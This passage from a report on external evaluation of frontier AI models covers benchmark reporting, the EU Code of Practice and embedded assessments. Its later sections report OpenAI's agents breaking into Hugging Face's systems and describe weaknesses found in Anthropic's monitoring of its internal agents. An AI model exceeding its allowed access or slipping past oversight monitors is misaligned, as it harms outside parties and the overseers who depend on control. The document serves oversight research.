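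In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) looked more closely at biology and chemistry. They compared the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a checklist for reporting fixed sets of test questions. Two analysts assessed most of the tests independently, and the developers' safety teams could comment before the results were final.

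Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each met at least partially by one or more reports, and the other seven were met by none. No report included an example question, fully described how the developer had drawn out the model's best performance, or specified what results would have changed its conclusions. Individual tests met fewer criteria than the combined total suggests. The best-documented test for Gemini 2.5 Pro at least partially met only 5 of 19 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 20 for o3 and 11 of 23 for Opus 4.

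The format of a virology test affected whether o3 appeared to be better than o1. OpenAI gave o3 a version of SecureBio's test in which each question had a single correct choice, and o3 scored 59%, the same as o1. SecureBio later tested both models with a harder version that required them to identify every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. This does not show that OpenAI hid the improvement, because OpenAI had named the format it used and SecureBio had not yet published the one it recommended.

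Reed and colleagues covered only three reports and excluded expert red teaming and trials with human participants. Their findings also apply only to biology and chemistry, where outsiders contributed more than in most other domains. Nobody has made the same comparison for persuasion or social harms, partly because these reports contain so little to compare.

### The EU Code of Practice

Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it commit to outside evaluation that would otherwise be optional. Following the code is one way for developers to meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. According to the drafters' statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the safety duties apply to the most advanced models, such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

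Companies must bring in independent evaluators as well as run their own tests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the terms. The evaluators need relevant technical expertise and must follow strict security rules. Their access can include the model's reasoning, its internal workings and versions with the fewest safeguards. Charnock and colleagues read the Code as requiring at least AL1 access, and at least 20 business days for most tests.

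The requirement has two exceptions:

- **A similar model.** A company can skip outside evaluation if it has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one. As with Anthropic's rule for comprehensive assessments of Claude, a series of small improvements could escape outside testing.
- **No available evaluator.** A company can also go without if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. It could use this exception most easily in domains with few specialists, where outside evidence is already weakest.

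The second exception could become more important. The Code's drafters assumed that only about 5–15 companies would fall under the safety duties. They warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed the AI Act's threshold for training compute unless the Commission updates it. The few existing evaluators could not test that many models thoroughly.

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists four risks that the Code singles out for attention. They correspond to the seven domains as follows.

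| Risk in the Code | Corresponding domains | Outside testing in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Biological and chemical; nuclear and radiological | Several named testers in biology; only Google published nuclear findings |
| Loss of control | Autonomy and AI research; misalignment | METR and Apollo tested GPT-5; no outside test of AI research ability for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
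| Cyber offence | Cyber | Pattern Labs and the US and UK institutes tested o3 and GPT-5 |
| Harmful manipulation | Persuasion | Google's unnamed testers measured whether Gemini complied with harmful requests |

The gap between the Code and developers' practice is largest for harmful manipulation. OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion, and Google's outside testers examined only safeguards. Social and user harms are not among the four risks, although ALLAI says companies must also consider broader risks to public health, fundamental rights and society.

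According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the Code requires companies to publish summaries of their model reports with "high-level descriptions" of the results. A developer could do this without publishing the outside evaluators' own reports, so readers may not see the evaluators' findings.

It is still firmer than the developers' own policies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluation "as appropriate", while OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". The paper also cites an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with it.

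### Embedded assessments in 2026

Even a tester with generous access to a model learns little about how its developer uses it internally. Developers increasingly have AI agents write code, run experiments and do other research. The danger from a misaligned agent depends partly on its permissions, whether the company monitors its actions, and whether anyone responds to alarms. In an embedded assessment, evaluators usually work in the developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. They can examine internal systems, read documents and interview staff, as inspectors do in banking and nuclear power.

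METR carried out the first in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several weaknesses unknown to the company. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI but could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they delegated substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

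These first assessments were small, and one began only after the harm had occurred. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments that cover at least three areas:

- **Monitoring.** Evaluators would check whether the company watches its agents' important actions, detects harmful ones and has staff review the alarms.
- **Permissions and security controls.** They would examine what agents can reach inside the company and whether the restrictions on them hold.
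- **Alignment throughout development.** They would look for deception and similar behaviour during training and internal use, instead of testing only a version close to release.

Testing a model through an API cannot show whether a company's staff ignore alarms or give an agent more access than it needs. Staff may also start using the model before the testing is finished, as happened with GPT-5.

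Embedded evaluators could also run tests that depend on private material, such as OpenAI's tests of AI research ability for GPT-5.5. But they might see trade secrets unrelated to their work, and developers may worry about legal or reputational damage if the evaluators uncover misconduct.

The terms of publication will affect how much the public learns. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months. Under their proposal, the developer could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would state whether any deletion affected their conclusions. Serious unresolved problems would go to the company's board or a similar oversight body.

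In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive promised an ongoing arrangement. Wider access of this kind could strengthen the evidence on misalignment and autonomy. It would add less to the evidence on persuasion and on social and user harms, which fall outside the three recommended areas.
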